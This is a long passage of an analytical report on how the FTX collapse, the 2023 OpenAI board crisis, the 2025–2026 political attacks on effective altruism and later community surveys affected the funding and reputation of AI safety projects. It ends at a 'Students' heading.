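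Some readers of Karnofsky's statement wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more for the next year or so. One argued that talented people and good ideas were still available after FTX's money was gone, so each remaining dollar should achieve more than usual. A funder with savings can spend some of them early, which spreads the loss over several years and limits the immediate rise in the funding bar. Another reader objected that an FTX grant did not prove a project deserved rescue, and preferred three-month exit grants to give people time to find other work.

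The FTX collapse was only one reason for the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's available capital had already fallen over the previous year, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. Its spending was also rising, and more people were seeking longtermist grants. It would probably have become more selective even if FTX had survived.

Karnofsky did not mention reputation as a reason for the pause. He also expected no immediate change to Open Philanthropy's grants for global health and wellbeing. Much of that work was associated with effective altruism, but FTX's foundation had concentrated on other causes. This suggests the pause was a response to the shortage of money. He wrote the statement when the news was only days old, so it can't rule out a later response to the scandal.

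### Telling the three kinds of harm apart

The loss of money, the legal burden and any damage to reputation should have affected different projects for different lengths of time.

| Kind of harm | Projects most at risk | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of money | Those expecting FTX grants, and others competing for the same remaining donors | From November 2022 until other money replaced it |
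| Legal burden | Those that had received FTX money, or belonged to the same legal entity as a project that had | Mostly until November 2024 in the United States |
| Damage to reputation | Those that people associated with FTX or effective altruism, whether or not they had received FTX money | As long as people made the association and cared about it |

The effects of a higher funding bar and repayment claims are easy to mistake for reputational harm. If an AI safety group closed in 2023 because Open Philanthropy turned it down, the higher bar could explain the closure even if the group's reputation was intact. A donor might also have stopped giving to a project at Effective Ventures because she feared that her gift would go to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures seems to have worried about this, since it assured donors that new gifts would not pay for the settlement. If that assurance persuaded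 her to give again, she had been worried about the legal claim. If she still refused because she no longer trusted effective altruists with money, the harm was reputational.

Applicant numbers can give clearer evidence of reputational damage than donations can, if the project's funding is secure. A fellowship that had never taken money from FTX and could still pay its stipends had no obvious financial or legal reason to lose applicants after the collapse.

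## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the blame placed on effective altruism

The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI cost AI safety projects little or no money, so any lasting harm would have to come through their reputations. Two of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive had close ties to effective altruism, and within four days investors and journalists were blaming the movement. Most of the evidence about the directors' reasons appeared much later.

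### The dismissal and the return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business in 2023. Its duty was to see that the company's AI benefited humanity, not to earn a return for investors such as Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

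On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit as president. Microsoft soon announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal derailed a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion, according to *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an article published that week in the newsletter Obsolete.

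Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

### How it became a story about effective altruism

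The directors said very little in public about their reasons, and the FTX scandal had made effective altruism a ready explanation for commentators. On the Monday after the dismissal, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI's Sam Altman with FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried and pointed to the movement as a link between them. Roberts acknowledged that nobody could be sure how much effective altruism had contributed, but he thought it a safe bet that the affair would make the movement less popular.

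He also quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Armstrong's accusation was conditional, but he grouped together effective altruists, people who want to slow AI, and people who work on its safety. Readers who did the same would have included almost every AI safety fellowship in that group.

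In an opinion piece for The Information, Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, more directly blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and mocked Toner's job title at her Georgetown think tank. According to Semafor, he had told a conference a week earlier that worries about the structure of AI companies were beside the point.

Semafor made the most detailed case. It cited the posts that Toner and McCauley held and noted that William MacAskill had named McCauley earlier that year as one of a small group of "senior figures" in the movement. It also quoted OpenAI's September denial that any of its directors were effective altruists. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had given that denial to the technology site VentureBeat. OpenAI had added that the directors' dealings with the movement were largely about AI safety. The denial was hard to disprove because effective altruism has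 no membership list, but it was misleading about Toner and McCauley. Even Obsolete, which defended the movement against most of Semafor's charges, rejected the denial.

Semafor's reporter also criticized the whole field. She wrote that effective altruism had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that AI safety groups had cut themselves off from biosecurity specialists and from older civil society groups that study automated systems. This criticism covered projects with no connection to OpenAI. Obsolete objected that Semafor had not told readers about its own connection to the earlier scandal. Bankman-Fried had supplied $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch.

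The same article opened with Tallinn's remark about the fragility of governance schemes based on effective altruism, presenting it as part of a "growing backlash" against the movement. Tallinn himself concluded only that the world should not rely on such schemes to work as intended, which is an argument against trusting companies to restrain themselves. Toner and McCauley made a similar argument in *The Economist* six months later. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they thought events since their departure were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. OpenAI's new board replied that it agreed AI needed effective regulation.

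### Whether effective altruism caused the dismissal

The directors cited honesty rather than safety as their reason for removing Altman, which suggests that fear of dangerous AI may not have driven them. Their announcement said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* reports that Toner said at the time that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. In 2024 she added that executives had described a "toxic atmosphere" and told the directors that they could not trust Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

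The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the crisis for the new board and reported in March 2024, after conducting dozens of interviews and searching more than 30,000 documents. Its main finding, quoted by 9to5Mac (2024), was that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", in the words of OpenAI's summary.

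OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. The new board also had reason to welcome a finding that safety was not the issue, because the opposite finding would have alarmed customers and regulators. However, a finding that the old directors' ideology was to blame would have suited Altman's supporters, and the summary instead cites a breakdown in trust.

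More evidence came from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission and went to trial in 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. In a deposition described by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

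Altman disputes this. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit and does not settle whether the directors were right to distrust Altman. The old directors and the new board's lawyers agree on little else, but both describe a loss of trust, which matters more than the verdict to the question of motive.

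The makeup of the majority is also evidence against a plot by effective altruists. The board had six seats, so a majority took four votes, and the dismissal needed all four of Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Obsolete asked several longtime effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none considered him one. His name had never appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Semafor connected Sutskever to the movement only through his views on AI.

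In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the outside directors had asked him for the memo, and that the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Much of his evidence came from Murati. He also said that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, a competitor. He joined her in dismissing Altman that November, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the directors were a faction acting on a shared philosophy.

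Beliefs about AI risk may still have influenced how much the directors would tolerate. McCauley testified that the directors doubted their oversight of the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. A director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has more reason than most to dismiss a chief executive she can't trust, so WilmerHale's distinction between safety and trust seems too sharp.

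But ordinary standards of governance could lead to the same decision. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. If the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true, as he assumed, a board with no interest in effective altruism would also have had grounds to act.

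The best evidence that the directors had an unusual outlook concerns the days after they dismissed Altman. Executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That would sound fanatical to an investor, but it was a defensible reading of her job, since the board owed its duty to humanity and not to shareholders. The remark helps explain why the directors did not give in immediately, but not why they dismissed Altman.

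### Whether it explains how badly the dismissal went

Later evidence supports Semafor's criticism of how the directors acted more than it supports the talk of a coup. WilmerHale's review found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the review had concluded that the directors acted in good faith but did not anticipate the instability that followed. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

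Semafor attributed this inexperience to effective altruism's insularity. Obsolete replied that two of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and had only shallow ties to the movement. It seems unlikely that Toner and McCauley led them to disregard their business experience.

The directors also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to philosophy. Toner said they concealed their plans because they feared what Altman would do, and Sutskever testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". This explains why they gave no warning, but not why they had no convincing public account ready once he was gone.

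Effective altruism contributed to the dismissal most clearly through two of the four board members who voted for it. The evidence does not show that effective altruism was the reason for the dismissal, and it is only one possible explanation for why the board carried it out poorly.

OpenAI also changed how it treated the association, which it had played down in September 2023. In Sutskever's 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's connection to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The questions suggested that Toner had been close to a competitor. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was initially excited about a possible merger after Altman's dismissal. Sutskever said Toner had suggested the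 merger. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call between the board and Anthropic.

### Consequences for other projects

Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI, told the court she had worried that the board's new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She left after the company decided to dissolve her team at the end of 2024. Her account links the crisis to a loss of safety expertise on the board, but she also described a longer shift from research toward commercial products. Campbell worked for a company, not a donor-funded community project, and her complaint was about OpenAI rather than effective altruism.

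Tallinn, a donor who publicly questioned the movement's approach to governance, kept funding the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He may have become warier of companies with unusual boards, but his remark did not lead to a general withdrawal from AI safety.

The effects on other donors, and on partners and officials, are unknown. Semafor and Roberts name no fellowship, forum or venue that lost support, but they wrote within four days of the dismissal, before most organizations would have reviewed a grant or partnership. Reports of the 2026 trial focus on OpenAI itself. A proper check would compare company mentors, event bookings and government contacts before and after November 2023, and separate the effects of the crisis from those of other disputes, such as the attacks on AI policy fellows in Washington.

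A project harmed by the OpenAI crisis might never find out, whereas a grantee harmed by FTX's collapse could point to a missing payment or a letter from the estate's lawyers. An AI company could decide not to let its researchers mentor a fellowship's students, or an official could leave a group off an invitation list, without giving a reason. AI safety projects depend on AI companies and officials for access and influence, and investors like Khosla can affect how companies treat safety work even if they never donate to it.

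The FTX scandal also involved a different moral charge, that effective altruism had trusted a dishonest founder. According to Obsolete, early employees with ties to the movement tried to force Bankman-Fried out of his trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, and they resigned together when they failed. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism about him, but he stayed on the board of its American branch until 2019. In the OpenAI crisis a year after the FTX scandal, critics attacked two of the movement's members for trying to remove a founder they did not trust. People who disliked effective altruism could hold both events against it, but a donor worried about fraud had little reason to hold the OpenAI crisis against an AI safety fellowship.

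The effective altruism label may also have become less important to the story. Ortutay and O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, and Piedmont Exedra both covered Toner and McCauley's testimony in May 2026. Both reports included the former directors' stated reasons for dismissing Altman, and neither mentioned effective altruism, though two reports are too few to establish a trend.

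## The charge that AI safety is an insular network with few funders

The press may have been losing interest in the effective altruism label by May 2026, but any lull ended in September, when the Trump administration attacked the movement by name and bloggers and student journalists set out to map the AI safety groups connected to it. Their complaint that AI safety is a closed network was already familiar. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* had made it in October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis.

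Critics who call the field insular can mean that one funder pays most of the groups, that the same people sit on many boards, that mostly insiders check the field's ideas, or that the groups hide their ties. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

### What would show that the field is insular

Adding up each group's income by source would test the claim that AI safety has few funders. The field as a whole depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, but some groups depended on it more than others. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where the OpenAI director Helen Toner worked, got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The Center for a New American Security had also taken several Open Philanthropy grants, but said it accepted money from "a broad range of sources". Politico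 placed both in the same network, though CSET would have found it much harder to survive without Open Philanthropy.

Several people have held roles at more than one organization in the network. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director and later became chief executive of RAND, a large policy research institute. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at his discretion, and that September he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

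RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee", and Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Both statements concern personal profit, but people who know each other well might still judge each other's projects too kindly. Only records of rejected applications and recusals could show whether they did.

The charge that insiders check most of the field's ideas is harder to establish. A good test would be to count the reviewers from outside the field for the research that most influenced policy, and see whether their objections changed anything. Critics have mostly offered impressions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology". CSET said some of its researchers emphasized present-day harms, and Open Philanthropy said many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share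 its concerns about catastrophe.

Forecasts are another outside check, because insiders can't decide whether they come true. An *Economist* editorial, republished in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, called the movement dangerous but described its record of predicting fast AI progress as impressive. That counts against the idea that the field has lost touch with reality, though it doesn't show that the field is right about the danger.

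Disclosure can be judged by comparing what a group publishes with what the people who deal with it know, and by that test the record is mixed. Politico found many of Open Philanthropy's grants and Horizon's fellows through public sources. But a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of another donor network in April 2023 and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND explained that the document was not yet final.

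### The fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, according to Politico, and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen fellows in government and think tanks. Three worked for the senators leading on AI legislation, and a fourth had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license companies that develop advanced AI.

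Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the indirect funding and wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

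Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 only partly supports him. It invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

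The critics also alleged a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Raji argued that only a few large companies could cope with licensing. Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy, so he would not profit personally, but his philanthropy would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

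None of the congressional offices that answered Politico said it would give up its fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired one full-time. In a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical researchers complained that the network was skewing how policymakers discuss AI. Like Open Philanthropy's grantees, these researchers had an interest of their own, since they wanted Congress to spend its limited time on other risks.

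The Washington Examiner repeated the charge in November 2025 in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and added that Matheny had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The article again quoted Stretton's objection and Horizon's defense. The criticism had lasted two years, but neither article identified an office that had turned Horizon down because of it.

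Horizon's use of outside money was also not unusual. Open Philanthropy and Zwetsloot pointed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also places fellows in Congress. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have helped pay for the association's AI fellows. Stretton's rule would exclude many of those fellows too.

### A NIST grant and a NIST appointment

In late 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency respected for careful measurement, became home to the new US AI Safety Institute. On December 14, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to NIST's director about the institute's research funding (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

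The lawmakers criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competitive process for its grants, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They also complained that outside AI safety groups "hide behind secrecy". Their letter did not name the planned recipients, but the article identified RAND as one, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy specialist at a large technology company. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work that had failed peer review. RAND said the committee had misrepresented it.

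The lawmakers' main demand, open competition for public money, would have been reasonable whoever the recipient was. Politico added the connection to effective altruism in its first sentence. The reports on the letter don't establish whether NIST later gave RAND a grant, so this can't count as a grant lost to reputation. Jay Obernolte, one of the Republican signers, was not hostile to the institute itself. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, Obernolte and a Democrat presented a draft bill in 2026 that would strengthen and fund it.

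In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center. The employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said officials had rushed the hiring.

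Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for tasks the president had assigned to NIST, such as work on chemical and biological weapons. He also understood why scientists accustomed to well-grounded measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. That concern is about the institute's work, and would apply even if its head of AI safety had no connection to effective altruism.

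NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety the following month. VentureBeat described its sources as having direct knowledge but did not say they worked at NIST, and it named nobody who had resigned. The article is fair evidence that someone wanted to stop the appointment, but weak evidence of a staff revolt.

Two years later, after the Trump administration had renamed the same institute, its director Collin Burns seems to have lost his job over a different association. He left in April 2026, less than a week after he started. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If those reports are right, officials objected to his former employer rather than to effective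 altruism. The institute has since stopped publishing its research and still lacks a permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### The political attacks of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 people with money at stake in AI regulation were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its donors included OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has billions of dollars invested in AI companies. The super PAC planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. Its spokesman warned against surrendering America's future to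 "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

Leading the Future's sister group, Build American AI, paid for less visible work. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 a video to spread the group's message about Chinese AI. A contractor for the group also used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future blamed an outside vendor and said it had ended the relationship. *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked the super PAC's network to accounts that mocked people worried about AI, including one called "Doomers are dumb". Johnston works for a watchdog group that campaigns against the industry's conduct, so he is not neutral either.

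In April 2026 critics targeted a specific project, Humans First, which presented itself as a conservative campaign against unregulated AI. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, called it a fake grassroots group and traced it to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post with more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the findings "troubling".

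The central fact was accurate. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also found that Humans First had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project with early money from Open Philanthropy. A conservative organizer who had worked with the group told the Examiner that the partnership "just wasn’t going to work" because left and right operate and talk so differently. The Examiner noted that some people doubted her explanation, which doesn't mention the funding. Reputation may have ended the partnership, but the cause could also have been an ordinary political mismatch.

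A larger wave followed in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recounts how right-wing commentators who suspected a coordinated campaign began tracing the money behind nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and repeatedly traced it to effective altruism.

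The government soon joined in the criticism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", which The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treats as the start of the feud. A White House memo called the movement's ideology globalist and cultish, according to an Axios report cited in Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA y* (2026). Trump wrote that people who predict disaster from AI work for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, compared the movement to Marxism.

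Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he had at first taken the Defense Department's slogan for satire. He pointed to the movement's work on global poverty, but a critic could accept that point and still object to its AI spending. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, summarizes a more relevant reply from critics of the government's campaign, who say the attacks distract from growing public worry about AI.

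It is not clear whether any AI safety group has faced a subpoena or lost a government contract because of its effective altruism funding. On September 22, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate a different set of nonprofits, which oppose data centers and allegedly have ties to China, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). Three of those nonprofits had already received subpoenas in July. Congress could pursue donors to AI safety groups in the same way.

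Some people in Congress were meanwhile more willing to listen. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, recalls that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one. Mowshowitz, who supports Soares's cause, notes that the new interest came especially but not only from Democrats. A rise in total meetings could hide a loss of access to Republicans, which would matter a great deal to a group that needs votes from both parties.

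### Whether more donors or more disclosure would help

A dominant funder makes it easy to lump unrelated projects together. Suppose 20 groups share a single funder, so all 190 possible pairs have a funder in common. If four funders each support a different five groups, only 40 pairs do. If all four funders support all 20 groups, all 190 pairs share a funder again, and a scandal at any of the four could affect every group.

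Yet having all four funders support every group protects best against a funding shock. If the four give equal amounts and one fails, each group loses a quarter of its income, whereas five groups would lose all of theirs if each group depended on a single funder. Moskovitz has wanted more donors to join him, but the best way to divide the groups among them depends on whether the greater worry is lost money or guilt by association.

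Critics also cite ties much weaker than a shared funder. In October 2026 The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tried to connect several groups behind the calls for slower development. It noted that a leader of one of them, Guidelight, had opened an Effective Altruism Forum account in 2015 and worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. It added that Longview had received money from the FTX Future Fund, which had closed two years before he joined. It also connected another group, Encode, to the movement through organizations associated with Jaan Tallinn, a donor other than Moskovitz.

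More donors would therefore do little to limit spillover if they came from the same community. Leicht expects a surge of political donations from employees of AI companies as those companies go public. He warns that if the money goes visibly to the few existing advocacy groups, it will provoke a backlash that could harm the whole cause, and he wants a wider range of organizations to receive it. His advice seems right, although a critic with access to donation records would still be interested in an Anthropic employee's gift to a new conservative group.

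Disclosing donors can expose a group to criticism in the short run. The Stanford Review found Encode's supporters because Encode had published them. But secrecy gives critics a second complaint, which is often easier to prove than the first. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter AI rules, passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs while naming transparency as its top issue. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* raised a similar objection to Irreplaceable, a protest campaign that shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety and names no donors.

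A project that publishes its donors' names protects its reputation mainly among people who deal with it directly. A Senate office that knows who pays its fellow has less reason to feel deceived when a reporter asks about the funding. Disclosure would have answered much of Skaggs's objection to the Horizon fellows, but it would not have answered Stretton's, because he thought fellows should avoid subjects in which their funder had an interest, even if everyone knew who the funder was.

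## What surveys show about attitudes after the scandals

Surveys measure what people think more directly than press coverage does. Most surveys of effective altruism's reputation since FTX collapsed come from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises funders and charities and also runs the movement's annual survey. It asked about effective altruism in general, so the results don't measure attitudes toward particular AI safety fellowships or venues associated with the movement.

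### The community in December 2022

Rethink Priorities was already running its annual survey when FTX collapsed. It worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add questions about the crisis and collected answers throughout December. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, published in March 2023, covers 1,312 people, most of them at least moderately involved in effective altruism.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Later summaries reported a drop of between half a point and one point.

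Of the 951 people with ratings for both dates, 43 percent became less satisfied with the community, 53 percent did not change and 4 percent became more satisfied. Two-thirds of those whose rating fell lowered it by one point. Rethink Priorities also calculated a "probability of superiority", which adds the share of people who were more satisfied before the collapse to half the share who did not change. The result was about 69 percent, where 50 percent would mean no overall change.

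The recalled ratings depend on memory, but the annual survey had opened before the collapse, so Rethink Priorities could also compare answers given before and after it. Satisfaction was lower in the later answers too. The most committed people tend to answer early, which could produce a decline by itself, but satisfaction fell at every level of involvement.

Respondents were much more critical of the movement's institutions than of its ideas.

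| Effect of the FTX crisis | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Concerns about the movement's central organizations | 58% |
| Concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| Concerns about the leaders of the central organizations | 48% |
| Less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism | 38% |
| Substantial loss of trust in public figures or leaders | 31% |
| Concerns about the principles or philosophy | 25% |

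The question about lost trust excluded employees of FTX and Alameda, so the 31 percent who reported losing trust had lost it in people outside Bankman-Fried's companies. That is reputational harm by almost any standard. Of the 38 percent who said they were less likely to associate with the movement, about half chose one of the two stronger answers, and the rest agreed only weakly.

The loss of trust was probably smaller among people interested in AI safety. Rethink Priorities found that respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, had fewer concerns and were less inclined to distance themselves from the movement. They also had more trust in Open Philanthropy and in 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. People who gave higher priority to global poverty and mental health were more concerned. The Future Fund had concentrated on longtermist causes, so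 the loss of trust was apparently not greatest among the people whose work lost the most money.

Respondents as a whole trusted Open Philanthropy more than 80,000 Hours or the Centre for Effective Altruism. This was good for AI safety projects because Open Philanthropy was their main funder.

The survey may have missed the angriest people, because anyone who had left the movement in disgust had little reason to fill it in. But angry people who stayed may have been especially keen to answer. About 80 percent of those invited to answer the FTX questions did so, close to the 83 percent who had agreed to answer other optional questions before the crisis. The subject therefore doesn't seem to have put many people off, though these figures leave out people who never opened the survey.

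### The same community a year later

Rethink Priorities ran another, smaller survey of the community between December 11, 2023 and January 3, 2024. It recruited the 398 respondents mainly by writing to earlier respondents and posting on the Effective Altruism Forum. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 measured after FTX's collapse a year earlier.

Respondents nevertheless remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were at the time of the later survey. People whose answers Rethink Priorities could match across the two surveys recalled an average satisfaction of 6.9, but had given 7.4 at the time. That error is about as large as the fall in satisfaction that people reported from memory in December 2022, so comparing earlier and later answers from that year is especially valuable.

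Rethink Priorities suggested that people were really remembering a later point, when more about the scandal had come out. If so, satisfaction reached its lowest level sometime in 2023 and then partly recovered. It may also be that people misremembered and satisfaction had been falling slowly all along.

The follow-up survey also gives a rare measure of how the OpenAI crisis affected opinion, because it began less than three weeks after Altman's return. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction with the community, 13 percent cited FTX as a very important one, and 4 percent cited the OpenAI board. The OpenAI crisis was more recent, which, if anything, should have raised its share. However, the respondents belonged to the movement, and many may have sympathized with the directors.

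Scandals of all kinds were a very important reason for 18 percent. Slightly more people cited the choice of causes, the movement's leadership, or its record on diversity and inclusion. Too much emphasis on AI, other existential risks or the long-run future was a very important reason for 16 percent, most of whom were also counted under the choice of causes. An AI safety project could lose those people's support even without a scandal, because they object to the priority given to its work.

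When asked what they had done differently, 31 percent of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Only 4 percent had stopped working on the movement's projects altogether, and between 2 and 3 percent had stopped donating to them. The true figures for stopping work or donations are probably higher, because people who had left the movement entirely were less likely to be in the sample.

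Overall involvement had still declined, with 39 percent saying they were less engaged than a year earlier and 29 percent more engaged. The question did not separate the effect of FTX from other causes. In the movement's full 2024 survey, people who gave AI risk a high priority were about as likely to plan to stay involved as those who gave it a lower priority.

### Students

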